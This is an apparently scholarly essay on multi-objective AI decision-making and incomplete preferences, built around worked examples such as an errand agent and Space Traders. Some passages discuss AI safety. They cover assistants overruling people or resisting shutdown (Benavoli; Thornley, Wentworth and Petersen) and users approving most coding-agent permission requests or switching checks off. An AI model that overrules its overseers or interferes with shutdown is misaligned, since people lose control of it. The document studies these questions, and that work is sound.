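Hayes and colleagues object to engineers choosing weights on other people's behalf, and the same objection applies to engineers choosing the objectives. People can at least discuss objectives in ordinary words. A council can argue about whether air near schools should count separately more easily than about whether pollution should weigh 0.3 or 0.4, but only if somebody raises the question.

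### What a missing objective hides

Policies B and C beat E on both hours and privacy, so E has looked useless. Under E, the agent shops as a guest and fills in every form completely. Suppose this makes E the most accurate policy, because accounts hold outdated addresses and prescriptions.

| Policy | Hours saved | Privacy kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 4 |
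| D | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 9 |

No policy can dominate E now, because none matches its accuracy. E is also the best policy for an owner who weights accuracy at 0.6 and each of the other objectives at 0.2. It scores 6.6, and the runner-up, A, scores 6.2.

Adding an objective never removes a policy from the set, unless another policy had exactly the same scores on all the old objectives. Leaving an objective out can remove policies, and the owner never sees them. For example, if she cares about accuracy but nobody measured it, she will choose among four policies without knowing about a fifth.

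People sometimes discover a missing objective. In the guide's traffic example, a map showed bad air around a school, and the city split its pollution objective in two. The value vectors could not have shown the bad air near the school, because a total for the whole city combines the school's air with everyone else's.

The city then has to compute the set again. The guide gives no figures, but suppose these were three of the possible signal plans, and that lower numbers are always better.

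| Plan | Average delay | Pollution, whole city | Pollution near the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 12 |
| 2 | 25 | 45 | 11 |
| 3 | 26 | 46 | 3 |

With two objectives, plan 2 dominates plan 3, so the map would show only plans 1 and 2, both bad for the school. The council could see this problem, but it would not see plan 3, which solves it. The errand agent's privacy score has the same weakness, because it combines what a clinic knows about the owner with what a shoe shop knows, using weights that somebody chose.

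Designers can't solve this by measuring everything. If the scores on d objectives are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two policies dominates the other is 1/2^(d−1), which is one half for two objectives and one sixteenth for five. Hayes and colleagues mention a 2019 paper with some seventeen objectives for buying a single tank. If those seventeen scores were unrelated, one tank would dominate the other in only one comparison in 65,536, and nearly every tank on the market would be in the set.

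### Hours or minutes

Pareto dominance compares hours with hours and privacy with privacy, so the units don't matter. In minutes, B has value (480, 5) and E has value (120, 4), and B still dominates E. But weights, distances and hypervolume combine the objectives, so their results can change with the units.

| | Time in hours | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that dominate E | B and C | B and C |
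| Best policy with equal weights | B | A |
| Policies found with weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 … 1 | A, B, D | A, D |
| Hypervolume from (−1, −1) without A | 65 | 3,251 |
| Hypervolume from (−1, −1) without D | 64 | 3,368 |

A weight sets how much one unit of an objective adds to the score, so equal weights in the last column treat one minute as worth one point of privacy. The convex coverage set is still A, B and D, since every weighting in hours has an equivalent in minutes. But B is now best only when the weight on minutes is between about 0.01 and 0.04, and a grid of weights with steps of 0.1 skips that range.

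Hypervolume is less sensitive to the choice of units. If we convert the reference point as well, every set's hypervolume grows by the same factor of 60, so the comparisons between sets stay the same. If we leave the reference point at (−1, −1), they can change. Removing D then reduces the hypervolume more than removing A does in hours, but less in minutes.

Groups based on distance can also change with the scale used to score a value. With privacy scored out of 10, C is closer to D (a distance of 4.2) than to B (5.4). With privacy scored out of 100, C is closer to B (20.6) than to D (30.1). A display that shows one policy from each group might therefore put C with either B or D.

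A common remedy is to divide each objective by its range, but then the result depends on the most extreme policy. With both objectives rescaled to run from 0 to 1, equal weights give B a score of 0.65 and A and D 0.5 each. If the designers add a policy that saves 20 hours and keeps no privacy, each hour counts half as much. B's score then falls to 0.45, below D's 0.5, although neither policy has changed.

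Privacy also has no natural unit. Whoever designed the scale decided that 7 is two points above 5. If they had scored C's level of privacy as 9 instead of 7, leaving the other scores and the order unchanged, C would be worth (3, 9), above the line from D to B, and would join the convex coverage set. No dominance relation would change, as long as each policy's results are certain. If the results depend on chance, stretching the scale unevenly can change dominance too, because the average of the stretched scores is generally not the stretched average.

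### Learning the objectives from people's answers

Designers could try to learn the objectives from people instead of choosing them. Drago and colleagues' method lets a person call two pieces of behaviour incomparable, and it has to find several hidden scores that explain the person's answers.

Their model gives each answer a number. Let s be the sum of the differences between the two options over all objectives, and let t measure how unevenly those differences spread (√d times their standard deviation). The numbers are

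- first is better: s/2
- second is better: −s/2
- equivalent: α
- incomparable: γt + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its number. The parameter α represents how readily the person answers "equivalent", β how readily she answers "incomparable", and γ (unrelated to the discount factor) how sensitive she is to conflict. With the errand agent's scores and α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model predicts these answers.

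| Pair | First is better | Second is better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and E | 79% | 0.1% | 7% | 14% |
| B and B2, which has the same scores | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| A and B | 1% | 23% | 14% | 62% |
| A and D | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

This is roughly how a sensible person would answer. The price, as the first section mentioned, is that the fitting problem can't be convex.

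To see why, consider pairs in which a gain in hours matches a loss in privacy, such as A and D. When the options are far apart, in either direction, "incomparable" should be the most likely answer. When they are identical, "equivalent" should be. Fitting a model means minimising a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty for "incomparable" must stay below some fixed height at both ends. A convex penalty curve is shaped like a bowl, so it can only do this if it is flat. "Incomparable" therefore has the same probability, p, for two identical policies as for A and D. "Equivalent" has to be more likely than p for identical policies and less likely than p for policies far apart. Its penalty therefore rises on both sides, and because a convex curve that has started to rise never levels off, the probability of "equivalent" falls to zero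 at both ends. That leaves 1 − p for the two "better" answers, which is more than p, because "equivalent" alone exceeds p for identical policies. Neither "better" answer may be more likely than "incomparable", so both must keep some probability at both ends. Their penalties then also stay below a fixed height, so they are flat too. If three of the four probabilities never change, the fourth can't either, so "equivalent" could not be the most likely answer for identical policies and an unlikely one for policies far apart.

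Most of the error shrinks with more data. But if the program gets stuck in a false minimum, the bound on its error includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. Drago and colleagues can avoid this for two objectives but not yet for three.

The answers also don't determine the objectives completely. A person who is very sensitive to small conflicts gives exactly the same answers as one who is less sensitive but sees larger conflicts. The program therefore fixes the sensitivity, γ, at some value. If that value is five times the owner's real sensitivity, the learned scores become (6, 4) for A, (6.8, 6.2) for B, (4.6, 5.4) for C and (4, 6) for D. B now dominates the other three, so the owner would see one policy instead of four, even though her answers fit both sets of scores equally well.

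With two objectives, Drago and colleagues can guarantee that every policy found by weighting the learned scores is Pareto-optimal for the person's real objectives, though some Pareto-optimal policies may be missing. With three, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers, and the learned ones may be blends of hours, privacy and money that nobody would recognise. Above three, the guarantees are not useful. Drago and colleagues mention an alternative by Mu and colleagues (2025), who give the person a weighting along with the two options and ask which is better under it. This removes the ambiguity, but the person has to think in numerical weights, which asking for comparisons of behaviour was partly meant to avoid.

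Using the model also requires knowing how many objectives there are. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, studies that question. The minimum number of objectives needed to represent an incomplete ranking is the smallest number of complete rankings that agree on exactly the pairs the person has ranked. Two are enough for the errand agent's five policies, because the ranking by hours (A, B, C, E, D) and the ranking by privacy (D, C, B, E, A) agree only that B and C are better than E.

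Finding the smallest number of objectives is NP-hard in general, and no fast method can come reasonably close in every case unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Drago and colleagues (2026) give a fast method that uses as many objectives as there are options in the largest group in which no two can be compared. For the errand agent, that group is A, B, C and D, so the method would use four objectives where two are enough. They therefore assume that an engineer already knows which criteria matter and tells the person, so the engineer still decides what counts.

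### The case against forcing an answer

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also want people to be able to answer "incomparable", but for a different reason. They study a game in which an assistant tries to serve a person whose utility function it doesn't know. The assistant can act, do nothing, or leave the decision to her, and she can switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that the assistant has less reason to defer to her if it is very certain of what she wants and believes she is irrational.

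Benavoli and colleagues prove that forced answers can make a person look irrational. If she has to choose between two incomparable options, she may choose at random and reverse her answer when asked again. An assistant that assumes complete preferences would treat the reversal as a mistake. By this argument, a questionnaire without an "incomparable" button gives the assistant a reason to overrule her.

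A reversal could be a mistake, and one pair of options is not enough to tell, but a third option can help. Suppose the owner chooses A over D half the time, and chooses an improved A, which saves one more hour, over A 95 per cent of the time. Under the standard model, with one utility number for each option, A and D are equal, so she should also choose the improved A over D 95 per cent of the time. If she still splits evenly between the improved A and D, no assignment of single numbers fits her choices. A program can test this version of the small-improvement argument from the first section.

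Drago and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and others in which people who could put off a choice were more consistent than people who had to choose. An "incomparable" button may also attract people who are tired or in a hurry, so designers would need to check how people use it.

Benavoli and colleagues don't want to leave every value open. They argue that an instruction to shut down should have lexical priority, meaning that no gain on the assistant's other tasks can outweigh it. A Pareto coverage set would not ensure this. If obeying shutdown were one more objective, a policy that ignored the instruction and finished more tasks could be undominated, and a person could pick it. Designers who agree with Benavoli and colleagues must exclude such policies before anyone sees the set.

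### Does a pick reveal a ranking or settle a case?

Suppose only A and D are available this month, and the owner picks A. On one reading, she had a complete ranking all along, and her pick reveals part of it. Hayes and colleagues take this view when they assume that she has a utility function, even if it stays implicit in her decision. The definition of a coverage set relies on the same assumption, since the set must contain a best policy for her utility function, whatever that function turns out to be.

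On the other reading, her ranking is incomplete. Representing it takes a set of utility functions, and it does not order A and D. Taking A is reasonable because D is not better, and taking D would have been reasonable too. Her choice decides what the agent does this month, but her ranking still leaves the two unordered.

| What happens next | If the pick revealed a ranking | If the pick settled one case |
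|---|---|---|
| She takes D the following month | She made a mistake or changed her mind | Nothing needs explaining |
| D starts to save six minutes a month | She should stay with A, unless the two were almost tied | She may take either |
| The agent must choose between A and B without asking | Her pick is evidence for A | Her pick is irrelevant |

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew a related distinction in their 1977 essay *Picking and Choosing*. In their terms, we choose when we take an option because we prefer it, and we pick when we have no preference but have to take something, as with identical tins on a supermarket shelf. The owner chooses when she takes B over E. If she doesn't care which shops the agent uses, she picks when she takes B over B2.

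Taking A over D is harder to classify. As in choosing, she has serious reasons for each option, but as in picking, they don't make her prefer one. The difference from picking matters if somebody later swaps her option for the other. She wouldn't mind getting B2 instead of B, but she might mind a great deal if every shop in town had her file because a program had treated A and D as interchangeable.

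The owner's pick might also bind her later, even if it didn't reveal a value she already held. Ruth Chang has argued that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one and thereby give herself a new reason to favour it. The owner might decide to be someone who guards her privacy, and then D would be the right policy next month as well. But she might have picked D only because she was in a hurry, and the record of her pick would look the same.

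### When the system stores the pick

Suppose the system stores each pick as evidence about the owner's weights. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, give a version of the theory behind this. They assume that a hidden weight vector w governs a person's answers, apart from some random error. The probability that she takes option i over option j is

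exp(η w·Vᵢ) / ( exp(η w·Vᵢ) + exp(η w·Vⱼ) )

where η is larger for someone who makes fewer errors. The number of comparisons needed to estimate w grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many answers.

Before the owner's first pick, suppose the system treats every weight on hours from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average is 0.5, which gives B a score of 6.5 and A a score of 5, so it would choose B for her. Then she takes A over D. If she never makes errors, her weight on hours must be at least 0.5, and the average rises to 0.75. A now scores 7.5 and B scores 7.25. The next time the system chooses for her, it gives her A and her privacy falls from 5 to 0. (Allowing for errors, with η = 1, lowers the average only to 0.74, and A still wins.)

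If her weight really is about 0.75, the system should do this. But if she was settling a hard case between two extremes, the system has used that pick to make a different decision, one where B was a compromise, even though she never said that A was better than B.

More data doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose she takes A ten times and D ten times. With η = 1, there is then a 95 per cent probability that her weight on hours lies between about 0.46 and 0.54, a narrower range than before. The system would assign near certainty to her weighing an hour and a point of privacy equally, when her picks may only show that she has no fixed rate of exchange. The formula can't represent that possibility. At one point Cherukuri and Lala define a preference more loosely, requiring only that some weight vector in an allowed set favours the option. With a wide enough set, she could then prefer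 A to D and also D to A. But their guarantee concerns a single true vector.

When the owner chooses a policy, the system could record its name and also ask whether it was clearly better or the decision was hard. If she says that B is clearly better than A, and she uses weighted sums, the system can rule out weights on hours above 5/7 in later decisions. If she chooses A over D but calls them incomparable, it can record the date, the options and the result without changing its limits on her weights. She would have to answer more questions, because the system couldn't use one hard choice to decide the next.

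A choice should sometimes be binding even though it reveals nothing about weights. If a council picks a schedule for its reservoir and farmers plant their crops accordingly, the council owes them some consistency, even if its members prefer a different schedule by summer. A person acting only for herself may also want to be consistent, to avoid a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave her worse off.

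## What goes wrong when the choice is made afresh at every step?

Suppose an agent makes two moves, and each move can earn (3, 0), (0, 3) or (2, 2). None of these dominates another, so whichever the agent takes seems fine. But if it takes (3, 0) and then (0, 3), it ends up with (3, 3), whereas taking (2, 2) twice would have earned (4, 4).

| First move | Then (3, 0) | Then (2, 2) | Then (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
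| (3, 0) | (6, 0) | (5, 2) | (3, 3) |
| (2, 2) | (5, 2) | (4, 4) | (2, 5) |
| (0, 3) | (3, 3) | (2, 5) | (0, 6) |

Of the possible totals after two moves, only (3, 3) is dominated, and an agent that picks its moves at random gets it two times in nine. Dominated totals are much more common in longer tasks, because any run that contains both (3, 0) and (0, 3) would do better with two moves of (2, 2) in their place. Over ten random moves, the agent avoids combining them in only about 3.5 per cent of runs.

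An agent with fixed weights never makes this mistake, because (3, 0) is its best move only if the first objective has more than two thirds of the weight, and (0, 3) only if that objective has less than one third. An agent that goes by dominance alone can choose (3, 0) on one move and (0, 3) on the next, as though its weights had changed.

The errand agent's owner can do the same thing from month to month. If she picks A one month and D the next, each pick may be reasonable, but she ends up with (10, 10). Picking B in both months would have given her (16, 10).

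### The money-pump argument

Some philosophers think cases like this show that incomplete preferences are irrational. According to Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a money-pump argument describes a situation in which an otherwise rational person pays for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she would face. In the usual example, she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so she pays for each swap and ends up with what she started with.

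The version for incomplete preferences needs only two swaps. Suppose the owner has policy A, worth (10, 0), and can swap it for D, worth (0, 10). She can't rank them, so she may accept. She can then swap D for a slightly worse version of A, worth (9, 0). She can't rank those either, so she may accept again, which leaves her an hour a month worse off than if she had kept A.

Her preferences allow this loss but don't force it, since she could have refused either swap. So the argument succeeds only if it is irrational to have preferences that even allow such a loss.

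She might accept only swaps that are clear improvements. This protects her here, but it fails if the second swap offers a better version of A, worth (10.1, 0), because she will already have refused to give up A for D. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) makes this point about an earlier proposal of the same kind. Its main claim is that the theorems people cite don't show that every agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, doesn't show that an agent who violates its axioms will lose anything.

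Thornley instead suggests never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. Once the owner has given up A for D, she can't accept (9, 0), and she still hasn't had to rank A and D.

Defenders of the money-pump argument can object that A is no longer available by then, so it shouldn't affect what she does next. This objection relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still reachable from there. Someone with complete preferences has little reason to reject the principle, because she can take the best option left. For someone with gaps in her ranking, though, the principle rules out a useful way to choose between options she can't rank, which is to consider the options she has already given up.

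### A rule that considers the whole run

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this idea into a precise rule. It builds on Strong Maximality, which Bradley (2015) proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Strong Maximality discards every option that is worse than another, then every option exactly as good as a discarded one, and so on until nothing changes. With value vectors, anything equal to a dominated vector is itself dominated, so the first step is enough and the strongly maximal policies are the undominated ones.

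Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this throughout a run. At any point, a policy p for the remaining steps is permissible if and only if

(a) p is strongly maximal among the policies still available, and

(b) no acceptable policy available earlier was better than the complete course of action that p would finish.

In the two-move example, nothing comes before the first move, so only condition (a) applies, and it rules out both ways of reaching (3, 3). Suppose the agent takes (3, 0). It can still reach totals of (6, 0), (5, 2) and (3, 3). None of these dominates another, so all three pass condition (a), and an agent that looks only ahead may end up with (3, 3). Condition (b) rules out (3, 3) because (4, 4) was available at the start. The agent may therefore take (3, 0) again or (2, 2), but not (0, 3).

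The rule still allows all five undominated totals in the table. In a longer run, the agent only has to remember whether it has taken (3, 0) or (0, 3), and then avoid the other. Condition (b) never makes the agent choose something it considers worse, since the condition only removes some of the options that condition (a) allows.

Petersen proves that agents following the rule never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. For agents that reconsider their plans at every step, the proof covers random events as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof for agents that reason backwards from the end of the task doesn't need that condition. For random events, both proofs assume that preferences stay the same throughout.

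When unexpected options appear, Petersen's extended rule can settle some comparisons that the owner left open. Suppose she turns down the improved A, worth (10.1, 0), for D, and then gets an unexpected chance to swap D for the ordinary A. Under the rule, she must refuse, even though she has never ranked A and D, because she knew she could have had something better than A.

Petersen calls this effect trammelling, and proves that it never settles the choice between options that are unranked against each other and that no other option beats. A stronger result, which limits how many gaps can close, requires that if X is comparable with Y, and Y with Z, then X is comparable with Z. Pareto dominance doesn't satisfy this condition, because B and C both beat E but aren't comparable with each other.

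### Would an agent do better by filling the gaps?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better, by its own standards, if it commits in advance to more complete preferences. In their example, an agent choosing pizza prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of the others. It refuses to swap anchovy for mushroom or the reverse.

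To see how a commitment could help, suppose that on half of all evenings the agent starts with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy. On the other half it starts with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. It has four policies.

| Policy | What it eats |
|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Mushroom half the time, anchovy half the time |
| Accept both swaps | Anchovy half the time, pepperoni half the time |
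| Accept only the swap to anchovy | Always anchovy |
| Accept only the swap to pepperoni | Mushroom half the time, pepperoni half the time |

Accepting both is better than refusing both, because the agent eats anchovy just as often and gets pepperoni instead of mushroom. An agent that commits to accepting both acts as though it ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which is a complete ranking.

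The argument assumes what Wentworth and Lorell call strong incompleteness, which means that some option is unranked against two others, one of which is better than the other. Without such a case, we could treat the gaps as ties and describe the preferences with a single utility function. The agent must also be able to commit itself in advance and have a good idea of which swaps it will be able to make. Finally, the argument assumes that the agent refuses every swap between unranked options unless it makes a commitment. Thornley objects to this because refusing is only one of many ways to act without a preference.

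Petersen's rule works without that assumption. In the table, it rules out refusing both swaps and allows the other three policies, none of which is better than another. The agent can therefore avoid the dominated policy without ranking anchovy against anything. More generally, if an agent never follows a policy that is worse than an available alternative, no commitment can make it better off by its own standards.

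In a discussion with Petersen, Wentworth replied that the rule only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start, because the agent somehow settles on one permissible policy and then behaves as if it had a complete ranking that favoured that policy. Petersen answered that picking an option doesn't mean preferring it. If a hungry and thirsty mule can't rank hay against water, we can predict where it will end up once it starts walking towards the hay, but it might go to the water next time.

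Both are right, but about different things. During one run, we may not be able to tell the agent from one with complete preferences, but over many runs we can. If the aim is to leave values to a person, it also matters who makes the first choice, because an agent that picks a permissible policy at random completes the ranking for that run without asking anyone.

The dispute arose from Thornley's proposal for AI systems that have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, and so have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Wentworth worried that an agent that had settled on a course without a shutdown would stop its operators from changing it. Petersen agreed that the rule alone doesn't make an agent safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements.

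### Keeping a learning agent on course

Designers of learning agents have three main ways to make later choices consistent with earlier ones. The simplest is to choose one policy before the run starts and follow it to the end.

Another approach is to give the agent a target vector and, after each reward, have it aim for what remains of the target, as in Pareto Q-learning. This works well when every action has a predictable result, but Ding (2022) notes in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* that it has problems when transitions are random.

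In the third section, the errand agent's extra opening move leaves it with accounts or as a guest, with equal probability. Suppose the owner picks (4, 3), which is the average of (8, 0) with accounts and (0, 6) as a guest. If the agent finds itself with accounts, it can earn (8, 0), (6, 5) or (1, 7). None of these matches (4, 3), and the closest, by total difference, is (6, 5). As a guest, the closest is (2, 0). An agent that always takes the closest match therefore averages (4, 2.5), which is worse than what the owner picked. The agent can avoid this by storing, with each vector, which continuation to follow after each possible event, as Ruiz-Montiel and colleagues do with their links.

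The third way is to add the rewards earned so far to the agent's description of its situation. Suppose the owner's utility is the lower of the two totals. After taking (3, 0), the agent can reach a utility of at most 3, and after taking (2, 2) it can reach 4. If it learns separate values for these two situations, it will start with (2, 2). But the agent then has many more situations to distinguish, with 66 possible totals after ten moves in this example.

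This method also needs a known utility function. With dominance alone, the agent would still accept (3, 3) after taking (3, 0). If the utility function applies to each run separately, recording past rewards is enough even when events are random, because the agent can calculate the utility from the record when the run ends. Recording them isn't enough if the utility function applies to the average over many runs.

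### Local decisions when events are random

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a small problem called Space Traders. A ship carries cargo from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow, safe indirect route, a faster direct route that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, or an instant teleport that succeeds 85 per cent of the time. The table gives the probability of completing the trip and the average time, which is shown as a negative number.

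| Outward leg | Return indirect | Return direct | Return by teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | (1, −22) | (0.9, −19.9) | (0.85, −12) |
| Direct | (0.9, −14.5) | (0.81, −12.61) | (0.765, −5.5) |
| Teleport | (0.85, −8.5) | (0.765, −6.715) | (0.7225, 0) |

The owner wants the fastest policy that succeeds at least 88 per cent of the time. That policy takes the direct route out and the indirect route back, and its value is (0.9, −14.5).

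The learning agent recorded its expected rewards so far, but it received the reward for success only at the end of the trip. Its record for success was therefore zero when it reached planet B, whichever route it had taken. From there, the direct route succeeds 90 per cent of the time and is faster than the indirect one, so the agent chose the direct route home. With that return route, only the indirect outward route kept the whole trip's chance of success above 88 per cent. The result was (0.9, −19.9), which is equally safe but 5.4 units slower.

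Checking for dominance among the three return routes wouldn't have helped the agent at planet B, because none of them dominates another, even though all three policies that return by the direct route are dominated. Filling gaps in the agent's ranking wouldn't have helped either, because it had a known utility function and so its preferences were already complete.

Ding and colleagues trained each agent 20 times and counted how often it ended with the best policy. Some results for the variations come from Ding's thesis.

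| Method | Best policy found, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Recording expected past rewards | 1 |
| The same, with a learning rate that falls to zero | 0 |
| A penalty of 1 for losing the ship | 10 |
| The same penalty, with a learning rate that falls to zero | 20 |
| The same penalty, with an extra stop on the direct route | 0 |
| MOSS | 15 |
| MOSS, with the time costs of the two legs swapped | 0 |

When the learning rate (the α in Q-learning's update) stayed constant, random events kept shifting the estimates, so an action could seem to pass the 88 per cent threshold one moment and fail it the next. Thirteen runs ended with the slow policy described above, and two ended with a policy that doesn't meet the threshold. Letting the rate fall to zero removed the noise, but all 20 runs then settled on the same wrong policy.

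The penalty worked because it added the risk of the outward leg to the agent's record. An agent that had flown direct arrived at planet B with an expected −0.1 for success on its record, and could tell that another risky leg would take it below the threshold. But when the researchers added a stop on the direct route, the record on arrival was zero again. Redesigning the reward therefore works only if the task's structure happens to suit it.

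MOSS, short for Multi-objective Stochastic State Q-learning, tries to include the runs that never reach the current state. It scores each action a by

U(a) = p (P + Q(a)) + (1 − p) E

where p is the share of runs that reach the state, P is the average reward earned by then, Q(a) is the value of what follows, and E is the average result of the other runs. For a ship that flew direct to planet B, p is 0.9, P is (0, −6) and E is (0, −1). Returning indirectly scores 0.9 × (1, −16) + 0.1 × (0, −1) = (0.9, −14.5), and returning direct scores (0.81, −12.61). These are the true values of the whole policies, so the agent can see that only the indirect return meets the threshold.

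The agent has difficulty because it must estimate p, P and E while it is still experimenting. When the time costs are swapped, the best policy is to take the indirect route out and the direct route back. That policy's true p is 1, but the agent's estimate also includes trips on which it tried riskier outward routes. If the estimate falls below about 0.98, the direct return seems to miss the threshold. Ding tried collecting the statistics separately from the learning. This found the best policy in 13 of 20 runs on the original problem and 6 of 20 on the swapped one.

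In Ding's last method, the agent chooses both legs at the start by comparing nine complete policies. Ding concludes that this is guaranteed to find the best policy but can't scale to larger problems. With three actions in each of 20 states, there would be about 3.5 billion policies.

### Changing your mind midway

If the owner commits to one policy from an exact coverage set, the agent can't drift into a dominated one during the run. The policy covers every situation, so a surprise such as a failed booking doesn't require a new choice. But if she commits for only one run at a time, she can still get (10, 10) by picking A one month and D the next. To avoid that, she has to treat both months as a single run.

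It also can't prevent a loss if the owner changes her mind. Suppose the two-move task is extended to ten moves, and she starts out caring only about the first objective, so the agent takes (3, 0) each time. After k moves, she decides that she wants the lower of the two totals to be as high as possible. If k is at most five, the best she can still get is 20 − k on each objective.

| Moves before the change | Best balanced total |
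|---|---|
| 0 | (20, 20) |
| 2 | (18, 18) |
| 5 | (15, 15) |

Every move made under the old priorities lowers both totals by one. The resulting totals are dominated, but the owner is right to want them because the better ones are no longer available. Petersen's rule would forbid them, since it would have the agent avoid (0, 3) after taking (3, 0). The rule assumes stable preferences, so a system that uses it should stop comparing new choices with earlier policies when the owner says her priorities have changed. If it stopped whenever she picked something different, the original problem would return.

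An owner who expects to change her mind can choose a first move that leaves her more good options later. In the two-move version, every second move leads to an undominated total if the agent starts with (2, 2), but not if it starts with (3, 0) or (0, 3).

How much the owner loses by changing her mind also depends on what the system has stored. Suppose the errand agent is following B and has already opened accounts when she decides that privacy matters most. D, worth (0, 10), is no longer possible, and the best she can do is C, worth (3, 7). If the system kept only the convex coverage set (A, B and D), it has discarded C and can offer her nothing more private than B. Convex hull value iteration stores a set for each state, and its set for the state with accounts would still include the continuation that leads to C.

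## Where does postponing fail for agents acting in real time?

The errand agent's owner has always had time to pick a policy from the computed set before the agent starts work. Some agents must act before anyone can answer, and some make more choices in a day than a person can review. An agent may also meet a consideration that none of its objectives measures, or take an early step that rules out the policy its owner would have picked. In all these situations, something other than the owner's judgment determines the choice among unranked options.

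### No time to ask

Suppose a van pulls out ahead of a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour. The car can brake hard, which jolts its passenger, or change lanes, which is smoother but leaves less room for a motorcyclist. Neither option dominates the other. If the passenger needs three seconds to understand the choice and make it, the car travels about 83 metres in the meantime. Driving on at the same speed while the passenger decides is a third option with its own effects on comfort and safety, so the decision can't be postponed.

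Computer networks leave even less time. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection sends a full-size packet of 1,500 bytes in 1.2 microseconds, and the equipment has to decide whether packets from a video call or a backup go first. Waiting three seconds for an administrator to choose would hold up 2.5 million packets.

*Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) simulates a traffic light where two one-way roads cross. One neural network learned to minimise stops and another to minimise waiting. Used alone, the first never changed the light, so one road waited for ever, and the second changed it constantly. The combined controller counts the approaching cars' votes every five seconds, weights the two networks' scores accordingly and takes the action with the higher total. In 100 simulated runs at each of six traffic levels,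 it never matched either network on that network's own objective, but it did reasonably well on both.

Each driver in this simulation has a fixed preference from the start, and the program reads it when the car arrives instead of asking the driver. A real system would have to work much the same way, since nobody can vote every five seconds while driving. Drivers would enter a preference once or keep the car's default setting.

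The voting rule can also change what the light does. Suppose three drivers want fewer stops and two want shorter waits. The stops network scores keeping the light at 0.55 and changing it at 0.45, and the waiting network scores them at 0.2 and 0.8. Under majority voting, the stops network gets all the weight and the light stays as it is. Under proportional voting, keeping it scores 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.41 and changing it scores 0.59, so the light changes. Korecki and colleagues found that proportional voting did better at four of the six traffic levels, but the drivers do not choose the rule.

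### The weight that is already there

A preference-conditioned policy lets one network switch to any trade-off as soon as the weights change, but the network still needs numerical weights to produce an action. If the owner hasn't entered any, it uses the designers' default weights, which rank every pair of policies for her.

With equal weights, the errand agent follows B, or A if the designers measured time in minutes. With a default weight of 0.3 on hours, it follows D. In all three cases, the designers could say they had left the values open, since the owner can change the weight whenever she likes. But many owners won't, just as many people didn't change the default on the organ-donor form.

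The designers could instead draw the weights at random. Drawing new weights at every step can lead to a dominated total, as the previous section showed, but drawing them once for the whole run avoids that. If every weight on hours is equally likely, the owner gets D with probability 38 per cent, B with 33 per cent and A with 29 per cent. The designers have still chosen those odds, and the owner may end up with a policy she would never have picked.

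Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adaptive Alignment* that no system, however capable, could know a new user's preferences perfectly before the first interaction. Their proposed system starts an unknown user on a default policy, which is either the same for everybody or guessed from the context, such as short answers for someone who asks by voice.

### More decisions than anyone can review

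Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands on a computer. Many ask permission before each command, which in principle leaves every decision to the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone is little evidence that users approve carelessly. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

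| | Share of dangerous commands that testers refused |
|---|---|
| Early in a session | About 17% |
| After 50 or more requests | About 5% |
| Overall | 13.6% (143 of 1,053) |

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. But the test was easier than a real choice between values, because the right answer to a dangerous command is to refuse it. When two options each have merits, nothing on the screen looks wrong, and a user who is clicking through requests is unlikely to notice that there is a choice to make.

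Some people stop checking the agent's actions altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. According to The Decoder's coverage of an earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, more experienced users give the agent more freedom. In that study, people had some oversight of 87 per cent of the agent's actions on simple tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where there is probably more to decide.

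Agents can produce more work than even a careful person can review. In July 2026, the software developer Jarred Sumner described how about 50 workflows ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days under one engineer. To keep up, that engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day. If one line in a thousand involved a real trade-off, such as speed against readability, someone would have had to find almost 50 of them a day before anyone could decide them.

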